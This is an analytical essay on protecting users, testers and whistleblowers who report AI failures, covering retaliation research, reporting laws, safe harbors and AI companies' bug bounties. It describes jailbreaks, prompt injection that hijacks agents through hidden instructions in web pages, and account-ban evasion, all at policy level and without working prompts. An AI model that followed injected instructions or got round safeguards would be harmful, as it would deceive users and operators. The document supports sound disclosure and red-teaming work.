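*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that 57–67% of the whistleblowers it examined suffered retaliation. Harassment was the most common form (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%), and 13–23% received death threats. Fear of retaliation was a reason to stay silent in 43–83% of cases, and doubt that anyone would act on the report was a reason in 40–83%. The wide ranges presumably reflect gaps in the records. All 30 people eventually spoke up, so the study provides little evidence about people who never did, and cases that become well known may involve more retaliation than most.

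A field experiment gives better evidence. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) describes a phone survey of 2,245 workers at two plants of a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. The surveyors asked some workers directly whether their supervisor had threatened or harassed them. For others, the survey software recorded two out of every ten answers as complaints, whatever the worker said. A worker who complained could blame the software if the answer leaked.

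| | Reported when asked directly | Increase with automatic complaints | Estimated rate with automatic complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 45% | 13.5% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% | 7.7% |

(The last column pools several versions of the survey, so it doesn't exactly match the increases.)

The researchers could remove the automatic complaints from the totals because they knew how many there were:

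share who really complained = (share of recorded complaints − 0.20) ÷ 0.80

If 24.56% of workers have a recorded complaint of physical harassment, for example, then 5.7% actually complained. A supervisor who sees a recorded complaint should therefore think there is only a 23% chance that the worker made it.

The survey also tested a weak form of anonymity by not asking some workers to name their team or supervisor. This had no significant effect on reporting, and neither did friendly small talk before the sensitive questions. But the surveyors had phoned the workers, who knew they weren't anonymous, so full anonymity might still have an effect.

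The experiment has other limits. The researchers assumed that nobody made a false complaint, and workers had to trust the surveyors to follow the procedure. An older method doesn't require this trust because people roll a die in private and answer "yes" on certain numbers, but many ignore the die and give the safest answer.

No comparable experiment on retaliation bans or rewards turned up. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people 10–30% of the fines that result from their tips. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the SEC awarded about $600 million in 2023. Some whistleblowers therefore earn a lot, but the total doesn't show how many of them would have kept quiet without the money. A regulator also couldn't pay the nurse this way, because a needless refusal doesn't lead to a fine.

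### How an investigation can expose the person who complained

The automatic complaints came from a theory in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019). The paper considers someone who misbehaves, someone who knows about it, and someone who can intervene. The person who misbehaves sees any intervention but never the complaint, and can threaten to retaliate if an intervention happens. If interventions follow complaints too predictably, an intervention reveals that the whistleblower complained.

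Suppose an accountant is the only person who knows her boss is stealing. Complaining would give her satisfaction worth 30. Her boss has warned her that he will punish her if the company ever investigates him, and the punishment would be a loss worth 50 to her.

| Company's policy | Chance of investigation if she complains | Chance if she doesn't | What she gains by complaining |
|---|---|---|---|
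| Investigate every complaint and nothing else | 100% | 0% | 30 − 50 = −20 |
| Add random investigations | 100% | 20% | 30 − 40 = −10 |
| Also ignore some complaints | 70% | 20% | 30 − 25 = +5 |

She complains only under the last policy, because her complaint then raises the risk of punishment by 50 percentage points instead of 100. (The example leaves out any benefit she gets from the investigation itself, which the noise would also reduce.)

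Random investigations also make the threat harder for the boss to maintain. Under the first policy, he never has to carry out the threat because the accountant keeps quiet. Under the last, he has to punish her in 20% of the cases where she kept quiet, or the threat loses its force. He also risks punishing the wrong person. If 10% of accountants in her position complain, only 28% of investigations follow a complaint.

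The drawback is that the company investigates some honest managers and ignores 30% of complaints. An AI company shouldn't decide at random whether to act on a report that its model explains how to make a nerve agent.

Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, apply the idea to regulators who audit organizations, including AI companies. They assume that the audited company knows nearly everything about its own affairs and the regulator's method, and wants to find out whether a particular employee filed a report. To reveal very little through its choice of audits, the regulator promises that adding or removing one report will change the probability of any sequence of audits by at most δ. The company's chance of guessing correctly whether the report exists then improves by at most δ/2.

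Suppose the regulator chooses among ten companies and δ is 0.1, so the company's guess improves by at most 5 percentage points. Richter and Kusner prove that the obvious method, auditing the company with the most reports some of the time and a random one otherwise, picks the wrong company at least 80% of the time, compared with 90% for purely random audits. They propose adding random noise to each company's running count of reports and auditing the company with the highest noisy count. This works well once one company has many more reports than the others.

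Noise does little for a lone report, however, because the regulator can barely act on a report that may change the chance of an audit by at most 10 percentage points, whatever method it uses. Lone reports may be common. In the Bangladeshi survey, only 8% of the teams with one victim of sexual harassment had a second, and the tester may be the only person who has found a particular jailbreak. Repeated reports also weaken the guarantee, so a tester who sent thirteen prompts as thirteen separate reports would have no guarantee left.

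### When the company reads the complaint itself

Chassang and Padró i Miquel's result doesn't apply directly to a user who writes to an AI company. In their model, the boss can only guess whether the accountant complained. But the AI company receives the user's complaint, so responding randomly can't hide it from the company.

The result matters if somebody else receives the complaint. An outside pollster could ask a chatbot's users whether it had given them harmful instructions in the past month, and automatically record a random 20% of the answers as "yes", whatever the user said. If 3% of users really said yes, the records would show 22.4%. Only about 13% of the people recorded as "yes" would really have said yes, so the company would have little reason to ban them. The company would learn how common false negatives are, and could repeat the survey after changing a safeguard.

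But the survey wouldn't give engineers the prompts they need to fix a fault, and a user can't plausibly deny a prompt the way they can deny a "yes". An outside organization that passes on users' jailbreaks could give those users some cover by mixing in jailbreaks it found itself.

### Who the laws on AI whistleblowing cover

California has the most specific law. *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, bars developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against a "covered employee" for warning the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a catastrophic risk. A covered employee is someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must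 also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on their reports.

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, other employees are protected when they report violations of the law, including SB 53 itself, but contractors and outside evaluators aren't. The institute also found that employees can use the anonymous channel if they act in good faith, but have a claim for retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation is real. An employee who reports a hunch in good faith and then loses their anonymity may therefore have no protection.

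A customer can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services through a confidential portal linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. Critical safety incidents include deaths caused by a model that escapes control, but not a phishing email or a needless refusal. SB 53 also requires developers to publish a way to contact them whenever they release a new frontier model, but it doesn't prohibit them from banning people who contact them that way.

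The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who learn of a violation through their work. According to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, this includes employees, contractors and suppliers, and protection depends on having a contract under EU law. The directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026, but some member states may be late in implementing this, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide to the act.

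The European Commission's AI Office runs two reporting channels. The *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to an AI provider submit reports and answer follow-up questions anonymously. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that they should get a confirmation within seven working days and feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Customers have to use the *AI Act complaints tool*, which requires their name and contact details. The AI Office treats these complaints confidentially, but the tool excludes complaints about the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude.

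A US bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would prohibit "employment discrimination" against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. According to the bill tracker wtfvote.us, the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the same day, and it had gone no further by June 2026. The bill's ban on employment discrimination would not protect users who don't work for the company they report.

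| Law or channel | Who can use it | Does it protect a customer from a ban? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, retaliation rules | Employees, with catastrophic risks limited to certain safety staff | No |
| California's incident portal | Developers and the public | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | People who learn of violations through work | No |
| AI Office whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to a provider | No, and customers can't use it |
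| AI Office complaints tool | Anyone who gives their name | No |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Nobody yet, because it is only a bill | No |

A developer who builds a product on Claude is a harder case. The developer does business with Anthropic, but as a customer rather than a supplier, so the directive may not protect them.

### Bad reviews and closed accounts

The *Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016* protects American consumers' criticism of businesses. Before Congress passed it, some businesses used their standard contracts to penalize unhappy customers. Ifrah Law recounts how the retailer KlearGear demanded money from a couple under a non-disparagement clause and damaged their credit score. The couple sued and won a six-figure default judgment.

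The act voids any term in a standard contract that prohibits customers from reviewing a product or imposes a "penalty or fee" on them for doing so. Offering a contract with such a term is also illegal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act along with the states, says the act covers social media posts and opinions about customer service. ZwillGen, a law firm, thinks the act may apply to online terms of service, though probably not to contracts between businesses.

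If the nurse posts on X that Claude refuses ordinary questions about insulin, the act probably protects her post as a review. A clause in Anthropic's terms that threatened to close her account over the post would probably be void. The act doesn't define "penalty", but losing a paid account looks like one.

However, the act regulates contract terms, and none of the three companies' rules prohibits criticism. If a company closed her account out of annoyance at a review, it would cite a general clause about violations or risk. She could argue that the company had used the clause to penalize the review, but a court might answer that the clause doesn't mention reviews. The FTC's first cases solely under the act, against an electrical contractor, a flooring seller and a horseback riding company, all concerned contract wording. No case about a closed account turned up.

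Even if the company clearly violated the act, she might not get her account back. The act lets the FTC and state officials go to court but gives customers no new right to sue, although they keep any rights they have under state law. The act would also do little to protect the tester, whom the company could ban for jailbreaking.

### Proving that a ban was retaliation

A legislature could extend SB 53's retaliation rules to users. Under those rules, an employee who sues must first show that retaliation was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons.

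Users would struggle with the first step because a ban soon after a complaint is weak evidence of retaliation. If 100,000 people complain to a company that closes 0.1% of all accounts every week, about 100 of them will lose their accounts within a week by coincidence. If the company also bans five people for complaining, fewer than 5% of the 105 bans are retaliation.

Employees usually have more evidence of retaliation than users do. They may have years of good performance reviews, colleagues who can testify and emails from the manager who fired them. A banned user has a brief notice of the ban and perhaps a copy of the complaint they sent. A court could order the company to hand over its records, but few people would hire a lawyer over a chatbot account. SB 53 lets courts award legal fees to employees who win, and users would need at least the same provision.

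The second step would be easy for an honest company with good records. It could show that a classifier flagged the account and closed it before anybody read the complaint. If a person made the decision, the company could show what that person had seen.

The tester's case is less clear. If the company learned about the thirteen prompts only from the report, it can hardly claim that it would have banned the tester anyway. A literal reading of SB 53's test could therefore protect people who incriminate themselves, much like the aviation rule against using a pilot's report as evidence. But a court might decide that the company had banned the tester for the jailbreak rather than the report, and the tester would then fail at the first step of the test.

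An auditor could find retaliation that no individual user could prove. If 200 of the 100,000 complainants lost their accounts within a week, instead of the expected 100, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The auditor would have to compare the complainants with similar users who hadn't complained, and leave out reports that revealed a violation, because those could lead to more bans without any retaliation. This method is better at detecting a policy of retaliation than isolated cases. It would miss the five spiteful bans, since 105 is well within the normal variation around 100.

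### Complaints as a shield

Companies have reason to fear that people who break their rules would abuse a law protecting users who complain. A scammer with 1,000 accounts could use software to file a plausible complaint from each one, then challenge every ban as retaliation. Employees can't abuse whistleblower laws this way because each has only one job to lose. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in early 2026. If 1% of them had filed a complaint first, and each case took 30 minutes to review, the reviews would take 57,000 hours, or the work of about 60 full-time employees for half a year.

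A legislature could protect only complaints filed before the company first flagged the account, so that users couldn't file one to stop a ban they expected. But this would exclude the nurse, who complains because a classifier has flagged her question.

A better option is to protect complaints without letting them delay bans. The company could close a suspicious account immediately, whether or not its owner had complained. The user could then ask a reviewer outside the enforcement team to check whether the complaint had influenced the ban. Scammers would gain almost nothing by filing complaints, because their accounts would stay closed during the review. The company could reject most cases automatically by checking that the ban came before anyone opened the complaint. It would have to show the reviewer its records, but could keep the details of its classifiers from the user.

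Such a rule might prevent little retaliation, because retaliation may be rare. None of the bans described earlier has been shown to be a punishment for complaining. The rule's main benefit would be to reassure people like the nurse, who can't tell whether a ban is a mistake or retaliation. That may justify a simple check of the records, but probably not a right to keep an account open while a court decides.

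## Safe harbors for people who test AI systems

Even a law that protected users' complaints might not help a tester, because a company could ban the tester for the jailbreak rather than the report. Software security has had a similar problem for decades. Researchers break into companies' products to find flaws and then tell the companies what they found, but breaking in may violate a contract or even a hacking law.

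Many software companies now offer a safe harbor for good-faith research, meaning testing that aims to find and report flaws while avoiding harm. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to take legal action over such research. Under a technical safe harbor, the company promises not to suspend accounts over the research, or promises to restore them if it does. Researchers have asked AI companies for both.

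### Why software researchers keep flaws to themselves

In 2016, a working group at the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration surveyed 414 security researchers. According to its report, *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, 92% usually reported flaws to the company or through an intermediary, 4% usually published them, and 4% usually told nobody. But 60% said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a company.

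Companies also lost private reports because they communicated poorly. More than a quarter of the researchers had published a flaw because the company didn't respond in time, and another 20% had considered it. While 95% expected to be told when the company had fixed the flaw, only 58% were. Just 15% expected a payment. The evidence about slow replies is firmer than the evidence about lawsuits because it concerns what people had done rather than what might stop them. The group recruited respondents through social media and its own contacts, so it probably missed many people who had given up on reporting.

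*Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) reports how 75 makers of consumer electronics and software responded when two academics and two independent researchers asked for permission to test a product. The analysis left out companies that might never have seen the request and those that broke off contact, usually after asking for a phone call. Of the remaining 53, 15 agreed, but four of those wanted editorial control over what the researcher published.

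The academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies and the independent researchers from 2 of 20. However, at least 17 of those 20 requests came from the same European researcher, so the gap may be partly due to that researcher. Three other researchers agreed to take part in the study and then withdrew, two of them because they feared retribution from companies, which is the kind of fear the study was investigating.

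The same team surveyed 110 security researchers, of whom 22% had received legal threats. About half had feared legal action at some point, and about half of those had changed or dropped a project because of it. One respondent "sat on a vuln for a decade". To avoid leading people, the team placed its question about legal worries among four others about obstacles such as a lack of time or data. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to strongly agree that legal worries had stopped them from studying a product as to say the same of the other obstacles. But only 8% of those invited completed the survey, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

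Interviews can show how fear changes a decision, but not how often. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) describes interviews with dozens of researchers in the United States and Britain, and with lawyers who advise them. Some researchers had abandoned projects. Others kept the flaws they found to themselves, which made them targets for theft and bribery. A stranger offered one of them a life-changing sum for a stockpile of undisclosed flaws and the researcher's silence, but the researcher didn't sell. Others felt a duty to report flaws despite the risk, even those they had found by accident.

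The interviewees cited contract law as a risk more often than any hacking law, because their work often breaks the terms of service of the systems they study. Chatbot users have the same problem. But none of these studies compared the number of reports before and after a company adopted a safe harbor, so they are stronger evidence that people fear retaliation than that safe harbors help.

### What a promise not to sue leaves out

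A researcher can test a chatbot only through an account on the company's computers, so the company can stop the research without going to court by closing the account. A router manufacturer has less control, because a researcher who buys a router can take it apart at home and the manufacturer can't easily take it back. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that requiring accounts also gives AI companies more control over who studies their products than search engines have.

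In the earlier example, the tester would gain 5 by reporting but faced a 2% chance of a permanent ban, an expected loss of 200. A 0.01% chance of a lawsuit that would cost the tester 100,000 would add 10 to that expected loss.

| Company's promise | Expected loss from a ban | Expected loss from a lawsuit | Does the tester report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 10 | No |
| Not to sue | 200 | 0 | No |
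| To restore the account within a month | 2 | 10 | No |
| Both | 2 | 0 | Yes |

The tester needs both promises, but the promise not to sue removes less than 5% of the expected loss. A lawsuit is probably even less likely for most chatbot users.

### The 2024 proposal

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming", a 2024 paper by 23 researchers, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did this most often. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't count or check the cases.

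The paper describes the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its authors, who found that Midjourney's model reproduced copyrighted images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and opening new accounts was difficult because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

The paper also gives some of the most direct evidence that fear of a ban changes what people test and report. The authors and their colleagues had seen some researchers choose milder tests, such as studying text rather than more shocking images. Others waited for someone else to go first, or shared findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who still did this research, so it leaves out anyone who gave up. The authors also found that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly, which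 suggests some of the caution was unnecessary.

Longpre and colleagues want companies to make two commitments. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would waive any terms of service that prohibit the research and promise not to sue. Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal, and restore any account penalized for good-faith research. The company also could not restrict research because it conflicted with the company's interests. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid other people's data, and usually keep a flaw secret for 90 days after reporting it.

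The duty to restore accounts matters more than the commitment to "reasonable efforts" because a classifier can ban a researcher before anyone at the company knows about the research. Neither commitment would protect people from criminal charges, such as charges for generating illegal images.

The paper's most important condition for the legal safe harbor is that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith. A court could decide whether a researcher deserved protection from a lawsuit. For suspended accounts, the paper's preferred option is an independent reviewer. Midjourney had an obvious interest in treating Southen's work as misuse, because that work could help people sue the company. But the company has the logs and may get the blame if a reviewer lets a criminal back in. The company could keep the power to suspend people immediately and let the reviewer decide only whether they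 return.

OpenAI extended its legal safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the paper, but it did not reply when the authors emailed to ask whether researchers were exempt from its usage policy. In June 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre) still accused AI companies of "implicitly threatening to ban" people who demonstrate safety flaws.

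### HackerOne's standard text

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop reports that the safe harbor builds on the US Justice Department's policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law.

A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, even if the researcher bypassed a safeguard. It also exempts the research "on a limited basis" from terms of service that would interfere with it. A researcher could argue that this rules out a ban for jailbreaking, because the term against jailbreaking doesn't apply to the research. But the statement doesn't mention suspensions, and it doesn't oblige the company to restore an account that a classifier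 has closed.

The statement covers people who use an AI system for "testing, evaluation, investigation, and/or correction" of a possible flaw. The student who asked about chemistry homework and got instructions for a poison gas wasn't testing anything. Repeating the question to see whether it happens again would probably count as investigation, so the statement may protect the student's second attempt better than the first. In the NTIA survey, 17% of security researchers described themselves as accidental finders, and the share is probably much higher among chatbot users who notice a fault.

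HackerOne's guidance is more generous to testers than many companies' own policies. It advises companies not to decide alone whether research was in good faith, not to make protection depend on accepting terms when submitting a report, and not to withdraw protection later because of a disagreement. This would help testers, who may not think about reporting anything until a prompt has worked.

It is unclear which companies have adopted the AI safe harbor. HackerOne's announcement names Anthropic, Uber and others as customers, but not as adopters. The only count found covers HackerOne's older safe harbor for ordinary software, from 2022. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found it in 171 of the 590 programs visible to one researcher's account, or 29%. The audit's raw data is private. New programs get the older safe harbor by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI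 version, so its adoption may well be slower.

### OpenAI's bounties

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws. It covers attacks in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack another person's AI agent. The attack must work at least half the time, which excludes one that works one time in five, even though it could still harm a lot of people.

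The program also pays for reports of ways to evade account bans and of outputs that expose proprietary information about a model's reasoning. OpenAI therefore now rewards some of the results it tried to prevent in 2024, when it warned users who tried to see o1's hidden reasoning.

Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific fix, but the tester can't know in advance whether a phishing email qualifies. If it doesn't, the tester may have done the "unsolicited safety testing" that OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. The student has a somewhat better case for an exception but needs protection less, because the student broke no rule. The announcement doesn't promise to restore anyone's account.

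OpenAI has a good reason not to pay for most jailbreaks. A model can produce rude language in many ways, and paying for each one would make serious reports harder to find. But a company can decline to pay for a report and still promise not to punish the sender. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*, OpenAI's older security bounty had rewarded 409 flaws since April 2023. That count excludes any useful reports that OpenAI received but didn't pay for.

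OpenAI does pay for biology jailbreaks. In July 2026, it turned an earlier contest into an ongoing private program and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Participants look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to answer a whole set of biosafety questions. They must apply with their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a nondisclosure agreement. They also need an existing ChatGPT account, which presumably excludes anyone OpenAI has banned.

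Keeping such jailbreaks secret makes sense, but the public may never learn about a failure if OpenAI is slow to fix it. The program gives selected experts permission to test, so someone who stumbles on the same jailbreak while studying for a biology exam isn't covered.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's public bounty on HackerOne covers flaws in its software and infrastructure. The bounty's May 2026 policy excludes jailbreaks and harmful answers, which Anthropic asks people to email to a separate address. In its *Voluntary Commitments*, Anthropic also invites ordinary users to report jailbreaks by email. Testers can therefore report a jailbreak, but Anthropic's usage policy still prohibits them from producing one without authorization.

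In the bounty's safe harbor, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow the policy and, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort, but the safe harbor doesn't mention accounts. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, has the same clause and also excludes adversarial testing of models. Both policies soften the clause with a statement that Anthropic will generally presume good faith if a researcher follows its guidelines. Anthropic also promises in both to acknowledge reports within three business days, which addresses one of the main complaints in the NTIA survey.

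A safe harbor badge doesn't establish who judges whether a tester acted in good faith. Anthropic (2026) closed its disclosure program to new reports in May. HackerOne's records list that program as having the older safe harbor, but the program's text also kept the words "sole determination". In the records for Anthropic's current bounty, the fields for both safe harbors are blank, which suggests but doesn't prove that Anthropic hasn't adopted either one there.

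Anthropic pays for some jailbreaks. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (Anthropic, 2025) describes invite-only programs for attacks on the company's classifiers. Quartz (2026) reports that around July 2026 Anthropic announced a HackerOne program for jailbreaks that get its model Fable 5 to help with hacking. In its description of that program, Anthropic invites submissions from security researchers but doesn't mention suspended accounts.

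The same document proposes a scale for the severity of such jailbreaks. One of its four measures is how easily an attacker could obtain the method, and a method that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. By Anthropic's own measure, then, a jailbreak is less dangerous if the person who found it tells only the company, which is a strong reason to protect people who do so.

Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies in early 2024 and found that Google had a bug bounty but no safe harbor and no appeals process for Gemini. Google has since introduced appeals, and it may have added a safe harbor too. Its rules permit jailbreaking only within its own testing programs, which wouldn't help a tester who acted alone.

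| Program | Does it cover jailbreaks? | Does it cover someone who stumbles on a failure? | Does it promise to restore accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal | Yes | Unclear, because one version requires registration | Yes |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbor | Yes, if a company adopts it | Only if they were testing or investigating | No |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Rarely | Case by case | Not in the announcement |
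| OpenAI's biology bounty | Yes, for a set biosafety challenge | No | Not in the announcement |
| Anthropic's public bounty | No | They can email a report | No |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 program | Yes, for hacking | Only security researchers | Not in the announcement |
| Google's policies in 2024 | No | No | No |

### People who only claim to be researchers

A scammer and a researcher can type the same thirteen prompts. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its description of Fable 5's safeguards, where it writes that the difference between legitimate and harmful hacking is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization." A classifier that sees only the prompts can't determine either.

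Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts a month for jailbreaking, and 50 of them belong to researchers. If it restores the account of anyone who claims to have been testing, all 1,000 account holders will soon make that claim, and 95% of the claims will be false.

One reply is that real adversaries don't stop because the terms of service forbid something, as a participant in the interviews by Pisaniello and colleagues observed. This is a good argument against relying on the terms, but a ban also makes a scammer lose an account and some time. A company that restored accounts on request would undo that loss, so it needs some way to check the claims of people who ask for theirs back.

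Longpre and colleagues sketch a system in which researchers register with the company in advance, stating who they are, which account they will use, which sensitive topics they will test and when. If a classifier flags the account, the company checks whether the researcher belongs to a recognized institution, sent prompts that match the plan, and followed the disclosure rules. If the company still suspends the researcher, they can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer and with a deadline, such as 30 days.

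If 40 of the 50 researchers in the example have registered, and 10 of the 950 other users have registered under false pretenses, 80% of the registered accounts belong to real researchers. The company can restore registered accounts after a quick check. But the 10 unregistered researchers get no help, and they are likely to have no institution. Southen, the artist whose case the paper describes, might have failed the paper's test. The study of 75 companies also suggests that independent researchers already have a harder time getting permission.

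Registration has another drawback. People who fear retaliation have to tell the company that they are looking for its mistakes. Still, some companies already use parts of this system. Participants in Anthropic's public bounty must open their test accounts with a HackerOne email address and label their requests with their HackerOne username. This lets Anthropic recognize their traffic, although its policy doesn't promise to leave their accounts open. Anthropic also has a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals.

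A company could instead let vetted universities and nonprofits decide who gets access. Each organization would receive its own access keys and answer for any misuse of them, so it would have a reason to choose people carefully. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's user data. These organizations could also pass on reports without revealing names, much as NASA does for pilots.

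This spares the company the work of vetting thousands of people and makes it harder for the company to favor researchers it likes. But the company could still choose only friendly partners. An organization that has to answer for every mistake may also turn away outsiders such as the tester, who has no track record and might embarrass it.

**Review after the fact.** The company could also judge people by what they did rather than who they are. It could restore an account if its owner reported the jailbreak within a few days, explained the method in full, and stopped once they had shown it worked. The tester, who stopped after one phishing email, would get their account back, but someone who generated 5,000 of them addressed to real people would not.

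Under this rule, a scammer has to give up a working jailbreak to make a false claim. If all 50 researchers and 10% of the other 950 users each hand over a jailbreak that the company didn't know about, the company has 145 claims to review instead of 1,000. At half an hour each, that takes about 73 hours a month. Roughly a third of the claims are genuine, and the company gets up to 145 jailbreaks to fix. As with complaints of retaliation, the accounts can stay closed during the review.

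This works only if the company fixes reported jailbreaks quickly. If a fix takes six months, a scammer can report a method, get the account back and keep using the method from another account. The company also has to limit how often one person can get an account back this way, or a scammer who knows many jailbreaks could report a new one after each ban.

Reviewing tests afterward is unsuitable for nerve agents and biological weapons. A company can reasonably require advance approval for these tests, as OpenAI does in its biology bounty. It would then lose some reports from people who found a dangerous answer without permission, unless it also let them report it without sharing more than the original conversation.

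People who find a safety failure by accident can't register for a test in advance, and few of them will have heard of HackerOne. The student with the chemistry homework needs a much simpler promise. Next to the thumbs-down button, the company could say that reporting an answer won't put the account at risk if the request was harmless, and that it will restore the account if a classifier closes it by mistake. Scammers could hardly exploit this promise, because it doesn't excuse harmful requests.
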